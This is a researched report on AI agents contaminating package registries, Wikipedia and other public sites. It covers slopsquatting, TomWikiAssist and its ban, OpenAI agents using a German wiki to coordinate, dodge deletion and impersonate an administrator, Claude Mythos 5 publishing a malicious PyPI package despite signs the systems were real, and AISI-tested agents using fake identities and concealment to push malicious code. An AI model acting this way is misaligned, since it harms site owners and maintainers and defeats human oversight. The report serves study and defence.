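Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers the invented name on PyPI or npm, the next person or agent to follow the recommendation installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

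Spracklen and colleagues established the scale of the problem in a study presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of code, and 19.7% of the packages the models suggested did not exist. When they reran prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back every time. This repetition makes the attack practical, because an attacker can query a model, note the names that keep appearing and register them.

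In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The commercial models of 2024 averaged 5.2% and the open ones 21.7%, so the large improvement is in open models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, now does about as well as the rest.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates of invented package names. They counted some correct names as invented, because in Python the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it. After he checked every name against the live registries in November 2026, each model's rate fell by about a fifth. He tested models answering on their own, and an agent that can look up packages may do better. The five models he tested also don't include the most capable ones of autumn 2026.

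How often a model invents packages depends heavily on the task. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a personal computer. The models invented packages in 0 to 10% of routine tasks, but in 40 to 73% of tasks designed to make them do so.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these names could target users of several companies' models at once, although the registries' rules block some of the names. Churilov's cost estimate suggests an attacker could make a similar list for about $1,160.

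So far, few attackers seem to be registering the package names that models invent. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had gained a real package within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers also reserve names to protect them, so the 25 aren't all attacks. Churilov had accidentally left his list of shared names online for those six months, and the names on it were registered no more often than the others, though his sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which registries had previously found and removed malware.

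Checking that a package exists prevents the error only until an attacker registers the name. After that, the check succeeds and the installation goes ahead.

### react-codeshift

One invented package name spread through shared repositories before anyone registered it, as Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. On 17 October 2025, someone committed 47 "skills" to a public repository. Skills are text files with instructions for coding agents on how to do particular jobs. At least two of them included an instruction to run react-codeshift, a package that had never existed. A model had apparently blended the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

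Eriksen says that a language model wrote the skills and that no person seems to have reviewed them. Aikido later described the origin more cautiously, guessing that someone had asked an AI for a set of instructions. Either way, the mistake was in a public file that other people copied. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained it.

Eriksen calls the spread "viral, but shallow" and found no major project among the repositories. About 100 of them were direct forks of the original, and one user had copied the file into more than 30 projects.

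After Eriksen registered the package, it had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for automated copying and security scans, and then between one and four a day. According to Eriksen, the later downloads came from agents following the instructions, because interest in an unused package normally drops to zero. That is a reasonable guess, but npm's download counts don't identify who is downloading, and a few could have come from people or scanners. His package was empty and harmed nobody, but an attacker who had registered it first could have run code on the machines that downloaded it.

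### Two human precedents

People have slipped malicious code into shared projects without help from AI. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Jia Tan did useful work for more than two years, became a maintainer, and in early 2024 published releases with a hidden backdoor that could have given its owner control of many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

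In the other case, researchers at the University of Minnesota ran an experiment in 2020 to test whether Linux kernel reviewers would notice faulty patches. They used false names to send patches that appeared to fix small bugs but would have introduced weaknesses. In April 2021, the kernel's maintainers banned the university from contributing and began rechecking its earlier patches. The Linux Foundation's advisory board later found that none of the deliberately faulty patches had got into the kernel.

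The xz attacker spent more than two years earning trust on one project. An operator with a set of agents could try the same thing on hundreds of projects at once, with each agent fixing small bugs and answering messages for as long as it took. This would cost far less than hiring hundreds of patient programmers. The operator would still have to win over the maintainers, who approve work less readily when they know or suspect that an agent did it.

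Accidental errors also spread more widely when models make them. A programmer who misremembers a package name is usually the only one to make that mistake, but five models from four companies get the same 104 package names wrong and repeat each error to every user whose question triggers it.

Flaws added by agents may also be harder to clean up. The Linux kernel's maintainers could find and recheck the University of Minnesota's patches because most came from university email addresses. A project that learns a coding agent has been adding a flaw has no similar way to identify that agent's contributions if contributors never disclosed which agents they used.

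## How can an agent's edits damage an encyclopaedia or knowledge base?

Faulty code sometimes crashes or fails a test, but a false sentence in an encyclopaedia gives no such warning, so readers depend on citations to check it. Under Wikipedia's verifiability rule, anyone who follows a citation should find the claim in the source. An agent's edit can break this rule, or comply with it and still mislead people.

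### One sentence about a bridge

Suppose an agent adds a sentence to the article on the medieval bridge from the first section: "An inspector found new cracks in the bridge after the 2019 repairs."

An agent may cite a survey that doesn't exist. A checker can usually test for this in a few minutes by searching library catalogues for the title and following any link or identifying number. The checker has to look up the whole reference, because an invented one may combine a real author with a real journal. Some old local reports aren't in any online catalogue, so a failed search doesn't quite prove the survey was invented, and the checker may have to ask the contributor for a copy.

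The agent might instead cite a real source that doesn't support its claim that the bridge has cracks, such as the county council's report on the repairs. The link works and the title fits, but the report covers costs and stonework and doesn't mention cracks. A checker has to read the report to find this out, and without a page number that means reading all of it. Even then, the checker learns only that the citation is bad, not whether the bridge has cracks.

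Now suppose the report does mention cracks. One inspector found a few in the new mortar and judged them harmless, and two others concluded that the bridge was stronger than before. The agent's sentence is accurate and its source supports it, but readers will think the repairs went badly. A checker who compares the sentence only with the passage it came from will approve it. To catch the bias, the checker would have to read the rest of the report, and probably other sources, and decide what a fair summary would include, which reasonable editors can disagree about. If an agent slanted a hundred articles this way, each edit might be defensible, and only someone who looked at all of them together would notice the pattern.

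An agent can damage an encyclopaedia through circular sourcing. Suppose an uncited sentence enters an article, a local reporter copies it into a news story, and months later an agent cites the story as the sentence's source. The story is real and supports the sentence. To catch the problem, a checker must use the page history to see whether the sentence predates the story, and then find out where the reporter got the claim, since the reporter may have had an independent source. Agents could easily create such loops by accident, because a search for pages that support an existing sentence will tend to find pages that copied it.

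People have come close to creating circular sourcing without AI. Wikipedia had an article on an invented Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens until March 2015, and by then at least one non-fiction book had listed him as real, according to *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016). If an editor had cited that book in the article, the hoax would have been supported by a source that repeated it.

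### Wiki Education's review

The best figures on bad citations come from Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Wiki Education is a non-profit that trains people, mostly university students, to edit Wikipedia and brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its staff used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to scan the 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or about 6%, all created after ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles by hand.

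Only 7% of the 178 flagged articles contained invented sources, fewer than Wiki Education had expected. More often, the cited source was real and relevant but didn't contain the claim. More than two thirds of the articles failed verification for this reason, and in most of the 178, nearly every cited sentence failed. A checker who only confirmed that the sources existed would have passed more than nine in ten of these articles.

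These figures don't show how much of the text was false, because a claim can be true even if it is missing from its cited source. They also don't show that AI text is worse than students' own writing, because the staff didn't check any articles that Pangram had classified as human-written. Students misread sources too, though probably not in nearly every sentence. The text was pasted in by people using chatbots up to mid-2025, and an agent that opens each source before citing it may do better.

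Pangram gives Wiki Education its detection service free, so outside evidence about the detector matters. Researchers from Princeton and the University of Mississippi, working with Wiki Education's technology chief, tested it on student edits made from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT, and it classed all of them as human. False alarms on ordinary prose therefore seem rare, although the detector had trouble with bibliographies and outlines. Nobody knows how much AI text it misses, and Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update published six months later, acknowledges that the organisation has no good way to measure this.

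The staff spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the participants had probably spent creating them. They moved recent work back to draft pages, cut some articles down to a few lines and proposed others for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of those proposals, even though the articles were full of invented content.

From the autumn of 2025, Wiki Education checked participants' edits almost as they made them and emailed anyone whose text Pangram flagged as AI-written. Only 5% of participants had text flagged in live articles that term, while staff had expected about 25% from the earlier trend. Without a comparison group, it's hard to say how much of the difference the emails caused. Some alerts came from students who had copied an existing Wikipedia section, apparently written by an AI, into their drafts to work on.

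### How long hoaxes last

Nobody seems to have measured how long agents' errors survive on Wikipedia. The closest research is old and concerns hoaxes by people. Kumar and colleagues studied 21,218 articles that editors of English Wikipedia had deleted as hoaxes. At that time, volunteer patrollers checked 80% of new articles within an hour of their creation and 95% within a day. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of the patrol, 92% within a day and 96% within a month, but 1% lasted more than a year.

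Wikipedia articles get most of their scrutiny when they are new. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. One hoax, about an invented war called the Bicholim conflict, held Wikipedia's "good article" rating for five years.

These figures probably make Wikipedia look faster at finding hoaxes than it is. They include only hoaxes that someone eventually found, and only whole articles. A false sentence added to a sound article doesn't go through the patrol for new pages. infoDOCKET's *The Signpost Asks, “How Many More Hoaxes Will Wikipedia Find?”* (2014) describes one such sentence, which two students had added as a joke. It stayed up for more than five years, and many people noticed it without doubting it. It was exposed only because one of the two, by then a journalist, admitted to it. *The role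 of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) still relied on the 2016 figures and noted that there was little research on hoaxes.

The Wikipedia hoaxes that survived were long and looked like real articles, which is more worrying now than it was in 2016. Their median length was 134 words, compared with 71 for genuine articles, and they had many of a normal article's links and formatting features. The hoaxes that patrollers caught were almost entirely plain text. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) likewise describes hoaxes as generally well written and faithful to Wikipedia's guidelines. Kumar and colleagues showed people a hoax and a real article side by side, without letting them search the web. Participants picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Language models can easily produce correct formatting, so patrollers can't rely on missing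 formatting as a clue for much longer.

Software did better than people, identifying the hoax 86% of the time, partly because it also used the history of the author's account. In 60% of the hoaxes that patrollers caught, the author had registered less than an hour before creating the article, compared with about 3% for genuine articles. But an operator can get around this by registering an agent's account a few months in advance, or by having the agent make small, useful edits first. Kumar and colleagues also suspected that some hoaxers had mentioned their invention in other articles before writing about it, which an agent could do across dozens of pages in an afternoon.

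### TomWikiAssist

In early March 2026, patrollers on English Wikipedia caught an AI agent writing articles under the name TomWikiAssist. It ran on Claude through the OpenClaw program. Its operator, technology executive Bryan Jacobs, said that Wikipedia lacked important material and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). By the agent's account, Jacobs told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles itself and saved its changes without asking him.

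Most of the agent's work concerned AI safety and long-term forecasting. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent listed Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight among its articles. *TomWikiAssist*, published in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, calls the Long Bets article a competent summary that could have passed a casual review. The patrollers recognised the style as AI writing and raised the matter on 6 March.

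The agent then disclosed what it was and took responsibility on its user page for the accuracy of its edits. One editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude stop responding, which seemed to work, and another blocked the account. Gizmodo reports that the block was for running an unapproved bot. The Wikipedian also points to a rule, already in force, against using language models to write new articles. The agent later wrote on its blog that it hadn't applied for approval and that the block was fair.

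Neither publication reports a factual error in the agent's edits or describes anyone checking its citations against the sources. The agent's claim that its edits were accurate is weak evidence, because it also claimed to have been editing for weeks, while The Wikipedian dates the account's first edits to that same week. Given Wiki Education's findings, a competent style and real sources are also poor evidence that the text was sound. By the definition in the first section, nobody has shown that TomWikiAssist contaminated anything. The case does show that an agent could publish articles without approval, and that volunteers noticed within days.

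Less than a week after the block, an editor asked the agent about its purpose. It replied at length and gave a name for its operator, which nobody had asked for. Another editor posted the stop string again, but this time it failed. An editor who searched the agent's public code concluded that the operator had changed the code in between. The agent then wrote a complaint calling the string harassment, and editors took away its access to its own talk page. It kept writing about the episode on a blog and on Moltbook, though Jacobs said that he "might have suggested" this.

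On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. This one disclosed nothing, ignored warnings and used home internet connections that hid where it was running.

### English Wikipedia's rules

Automated editing on Wikipedia goes back to 2002. Anyone who wants to run a bot must first get approval and then supervise it. Editors developed this system for programs that repeat one simple task, such as repairing broken links. In a discussion that began in February 2026, some argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others objected that an agent can edit at the pace of a person, so its speed and volume would not look like a bot's.

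In August 2025, Wikipedia's community allowed administrators to delete suspected AI articles on sight, without the usual discussion, which can leave an article up for a week. Typical signs are a leftover phrase such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or references that don't exist. The rule removes the most careless work quickly, but it does little about the fault Wiki Education found most often, citing a real source that doesn't contain the claim, because that leaves no such sign.

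Under a guideline of 24 November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025), editors were not to use language models to write new articles from scratch. It was in force when patrollers caught TomWikiAssist but did not cover additions to existing articles.

The community closed that gap on 20 March 2026. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions if they know the language well enough to check the result. Editors soon narrowed the first exception from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", the wording in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), published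 a week after adoption. Under the guideline, style alone isn't enough to justify punishing anyone, because some people write like a language model.

Quartz reports that editors voted 40 to 2 for the guideline. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support among more than 40 editors, which is consistent with Quartz's count. The exact count matters less than it would in an election because Wikipedia decides such questions by weighing the arguments. This agreement was new. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) report in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* that Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the guideline, had thought an earlier one unlikely to last because the community was divided, but then saw cautious optimism "turning to genuine worry". The guideline applies only to English Wikipedia.

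### The dispute over the ban

The main argument for the ban is that agents create work for volunteers. An agent can produce an article with thirty references in minutes, but a volunteer may need a day to read them. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal contract under which editors take enough care that others don't have to clean up after them. Lebleu told 404 Media that reports about AI text had been overwhelming editors, and told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

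Arguably, the burden comes from unchecked text, whoever or whatever wrote it, so Wikipedia could make contributors do the checking. When Pangram flags a participant's text, Wiki Education removes it from the live article and asks the participant to quote the source passage behind every claim. Text that passes can go back into the article. This moves much of the work to the person who caused it, but someone still has to confirm the quotations, because a model can invent a quotation as easily as it can invent a book.

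Critics can also say that the ban punishes honesty. TomWikiAssist told editors it was an agent and lost its account. An operator who has read about the case might reasonably keep quiet next time, and one editor in the February discussion bet that anyone taking part could run an agent undetected. But a rule requiring disclosure has the same weakness, since operators who would ignore a ban would ignore that too. The ban at least lets editors remove a passage once they establish that a model wrote it, without first proving each sentence wrong.

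Supporters of disclosed, checked agent editing can point to Wikipedia's bots. In 2002 a program turned census data into short articles on most American towns, and another has been reverting vandalism since 2010. Jacobs was also right that Wikipedia has gaps, whatever one thinks of how he filled them. Wikipedia's failed proposal for a large language model policy would have let editors use a model's output if they named the model and checked the text and references by hand. More recently, a paper reviewed in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, proposed an AI system that the community would vet before use. The ban now prohibits some of the edits that system would make.

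The bots are a weaker precedent for agents than they seem. Approval works for bots because each does one narrow job that other people can test in advance. Editors could compare the articles on towns with the census tables, for example. An agent that picks its own subjects has no such narrow job to test, and even if it did well in a trial on bridges, editors would know little about how it handles medicine.

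The ban seems the better rule on present evidence, mainly because volunteers have to deal with an agent's mistakes and its operator doesn't. But the evidence is weaker than a vote of 40 to 2 suggests. Most of it comes from chatbot text, with no comparison to text written by people. A fair test would check random sentences from articles by agents and by people against their sources, without telling the checkers which were which. If the agents did as well as the people, the argument from verifiability would mostly disappear. The argument from scale would remain, as would the view of editors like Barkeep49, who told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that humans write the encyclopaedia.

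### Company knowledge bases

A typical company has none of this machinery. In Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25*, the librarian Diana Park points out that Wikipedia's openness, long the chief reason for distrusting it, also brings in people who check its content. A company's internal wiki is closed to those people. There seems to be no research on how long errors last in such wikis, so this comparison is an inference.

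Suppose an agent writes in a company's IT handbook that the company keeps backups for 90 days, when it keeps them for 30. No patroller checks the edit. A dozen people might open the page in a year, and the two engineers who know the right figure have no reason to look it up. The others trust the page because it's on the company's own site. Internal pages often have no citations, so a doubtful reader may have nothing to check the figure against. Then a salesperson copies "90 days" into a form for a customer, and the next agent to review the handbook finds the form and takes it as confirmation. An error can come to seem confirmed this way faster than on Wikipedia because there are fewer independent documents to contradict it.

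Public wikis can also have too few people to check edits. The Serbian Wikipedia has only 10 active administrators for more than 704,000 articles, according to The Signpost (2026).

A company has some advantages. It knows who owns every account, can revoke an agent's write access at once, and can ask its engineers what is correct. The error also misleads fewer people. But anyone who waits until day 45 to restore a deleted file, because the handbook wrongly lists the limit as 90 days, will lose the file.

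## Have agents contaminated public sites without being attacked?

In at least three cases in 2026, agents wrote to public sites without being asked to and without an outside attacker directing them. OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with notes for one another. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI. During tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. All of this happened during training or testing, and the agents seem to have done it to complete their tasks.

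### DSEWiki

DSEWiki (Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki) is a 25-year-old site for German-speaking programmers. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, but AI agents made thousands between May and July 2026. The researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the evidence on 4 September. Seetharaman and Satter reported it for Reuters the same day in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

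The researchers worked out from the messages that the agents had to look up answers to obscure questions, many of them about American statistics. The agents could read the web but were not supposed to write to it. The task ran in several rounds, with far less time from the second round onwards, according to *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. Some agents received questions that others had already answered, so finding those answers could save them a lot of time. The agents discovered that they could write to certain old wikis, where they left answers, predicted which questions would come next and exchanged ways to get round their restrictions.

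*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the researchers' timeline. The agents began posting on DSEWiki on 24 May, after the first test edits appeared on another wiki's practice page on 11 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting the pages. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. *OpenAI reagiert auf „Wiki Incident“ und kündigt neue KI-Regeln an* (Hesse, 2026) reports that at times they created around 400 pages a day while an administrator deleted about 100.

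On 19 June, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. One posted a notice telling other agents where to look if the original page vanished. Some agents posed as one of the site's administrators, using an account with an almost identical name. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down.

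Published counts of the activity range from 14,666 to about 18,000, partly because they cover different things. The figure of 18,000 counts messages on several wikis, according to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, though some news reports attribute them all to DSEWiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) and ICTbusiness both give roughly 17,000 for DSEWiki, which is consistent with Reuters' "more than 15,000 edits". The dataset the researchers released is smaller, with 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages under 3,103 names, according to TechSpot. The researchers may have left out edits they were less sure of, but the reason for the gap isn't clear. The number of names is a poor guide to the number of agents, because one agent could have used several.

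The researchers found the wiki in late August. They had started searching the web for traces of agents after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, a separate incident. About half the agents on DSEWiki had chosen usernames that suggested a link to OpenAI, and nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. This evidence wasn't conclusive, because anyone can pick a username or rent space on Azure. The researchers also saw that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly afterwards. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

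### Did the agents pass on false answers?

The agents on DSEWiki read one another's posts, asked for answers, pooled their results and told each other where to find the backup pages. But neither Reuters nor Willison reports that any agent reused a false answer from another.

Some of the posted answers were probably wrong, since the agents were working under time pressure, and a later agent with little time left would have had no easy way to tell which ones. This is a guess, but it could be partly checked. The researchers have published the edits, so someone could compare the posted answers with the official statistics and see whether the same mistakes recur. Finding out which answers the agents submitted would require OpenAI's records.

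The case resembles the invented noticeboard in the first section, where true messages between agents didn't count as contamination. Most of the DSEWiki posts may also have been true, but those made in an administrator's name were false, and the advice on getting round restrictions could cause trouble for anyone whose agent followed it. Part of the material therefore seems to count as contamination. The harm was mainly to OpenAI's own tests and to the people who had to clean up the wiki. The posts can't have misled many programmers, because hardly anyone was using the site.

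Nobody has explained how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that later agents may have learned where to look during training, but he had no confirmation from OpenAI.

### Other sites

Investigators soon found similar messages on other sites. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups on 9 September. Everyone they spoke to put the number of additional sites above ten. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, had counted 18. Von Arx's group had credible reports of 23, though she warned that all the estimates were incomplete.

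Most investigators identified the same core group of wikis, text-storage sites and two universities' link shorteners. The smaller sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. The investigators looked for text or usernames that also appeared on DSEWiki, or for work on the same odd questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. A long string of matching data is fairly strong evidence, and stronger than a shared topic, which another company's agents or a person could also be researching.

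Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a volunteer group called Swarmchasers that had found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites. But most of the finds were only a handful of posts, many had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers hadn't linked most of the new sites to any company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

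Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, including DSEWiki. He told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him and that DSEWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. He held "the people and organizations behind" the agents responsible, not the agents themselves.

### The dispute over disclosure

OpenAI said nothing publicly about DSEWiki until the researchers published their report. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely for this kind of activity, but that others at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

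OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. A spokesperson said that the company had acted in good faith and that the German activity did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face incident because the two were unrelated. OpenAI complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the findings before publication. It also disputed the view of Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, that the agents' efforts to tamper with the wiki amounted to attempted hacking.

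The next day, OpenAI changed its tone and acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" in a statement on X, saying its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised to publish a framework within weeks. But when Reuters asked a few days later why it had stayed silent and how many sites its agents had used, OpenAI didn't answer directly. It said a wider review had so far found nothing that matched the Hugging Face incident in severity or scale.

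Willison thinks a cover-up would have made no sense because the evidence was on public websites. This is fair, but OpenAI may have expected nobody to look, and apparently no outside researcher did for about two months. He also calls OpenAI's denial narrow. It covers only the legal team, so it leaves open whether anyone else resisted a wider investigation.

OpenAI clearly delayed disclosure, but the explanation for the delay comes from anonymous sources, and it isn't certain when the company found out. If OpenAI stopped the agents on 22 June, someone there knew more than ten weeks before the public did. But the agents might have stopped that day because their task had ended. Until the public found out, the owners of the other sites had no way to know whose agents had written the posts or whom to ask for help.

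### The Mythos 5 package

Claude Mythos 5's malicious package was more dangerous than the wiki posts because it ran on other people's computers. The model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, a security test in which it has to retrieve hidden data from a target machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the company that had built the exercise for Anthropic had set it up incorrectly, so the model could reach the open internet. As is usual in such tests, it ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's released models.

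According to Anthropic's detailed assessment, the model then needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It tried hard to get one, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It then published three versions of a malicious package, which was up for about an hour and was installed by 15 real systems. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security vendor's database.

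Some of the 15 may have been automated scanners, which install new packages to check them for malware. The leaked credentials led to a security vendor, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. No evidence has emerged that another AI agent chose or installed the package.

The package still meets the definition of contamination more clearly than most of the DSEWiki posts do. It was harmful, and it was in a registry that developers all over the world rely on. It probably didn't outlast the agent's run, since it was up for about an hour and Anthropic's runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours. But its code had already run on 15 real systems by the time it came down, so its short life isn't a good reason to exclude it.

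### What Mythos 5 believed

Anthropic has changed its mind about why this happened. On 30 July, it first said the incident was closer to an operational failure: the model had attacked real systems because it took them for part of a simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, that the systems were simulated. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

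To test the explanation, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had sometimes responded to such signs by noting that its next step would work whether or not the systems were real.

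Anthropic concludes that the model showed "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified what it was doing, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. The experiments support this conclusion better than they support the original explanation, since a model that stopped only because it learned the truth should have become more careful as the signs got clearer. But the experiments don't establish what the model believed at the time. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found only weak evidence that its statements didn't match its internal state.

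Anthropic is judging its own model, so an outside review would help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic also recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the result doesn't show how often they would take such actions on the real internet.

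Anthropic found the incident by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. It identified three cases, including this one, in which Claude models had got into real systems, but missed a fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In the other three cases, the models broke into systems or accounts, and Anthropic's summaries don't mention them publishing anything for others to install. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

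Mythos 5 had instructions to attack a fictional machine. Anthropic thinks this kind of behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for malicious packages, but the agents on DSEWiki also ignored limits on what they could write, and they were only answering questions about statistics.

### AISI's tests

AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave its agents internet access and disabled the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to know what the models could do with the tools a human attacker would have. The agents had to solve security challenges on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of them took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. The table breaks down the institute's 122 runs by model.

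| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they weren't independent and are a poor basis for estimating how often this would happen elsewhere.

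In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, opened a pull request and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was also suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

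This agent tried to do in a few days what took Jia Tan more than two years with xz, and the maintainer caught it. That is good evidence that human review can stop such an attempt, but it comes from a single maintainer. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's tests are also good evidence that agents use what other agents leave behind. One agent posted public messages on GitHub that offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. These agents were working for the same evaluator on the same kind of task, though, so the messages were unusually relevant to them. An agent also planted instructions where it thought unrelated AI tools might find and run them, but AISI reports no harm from this.

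AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and to notify the users the agent had contacted.

The institute accepts part of the blame. It had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and it hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. An agent may be more likely to break rules when its task is impossible, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

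As with the PyPI package, it's hard to know what the model understood. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people. Anthropic plans to assess these transcripts as well, and AISI is arranging a review by METR.

### What happened on Wikipedia

After the news about DSEWiki, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, searched its own sites for signs of rogue agents, mainly OpenAI's. It published the results on 5 October in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026).

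The foundation found edits that it believes OpenAI's agents made, but none on pages that general readers see. Almost all were tests in "sandboxes", pages set aside for practice. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation considers these edits potentially malicious, but thinks they were attempts to use the tool to fetch data from other websites. It doesn't report any falsified citations. The agents had not sought the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots.

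Some agents also took notes in Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. The foundation found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate, so these notes don't seem to be another case like DSEWiki. It also found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

The clearest problem was the agents' millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May of the service for querying Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia and hadn't verified a link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, said that agents pose challenges "that no one has solutions for", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents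 made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026).

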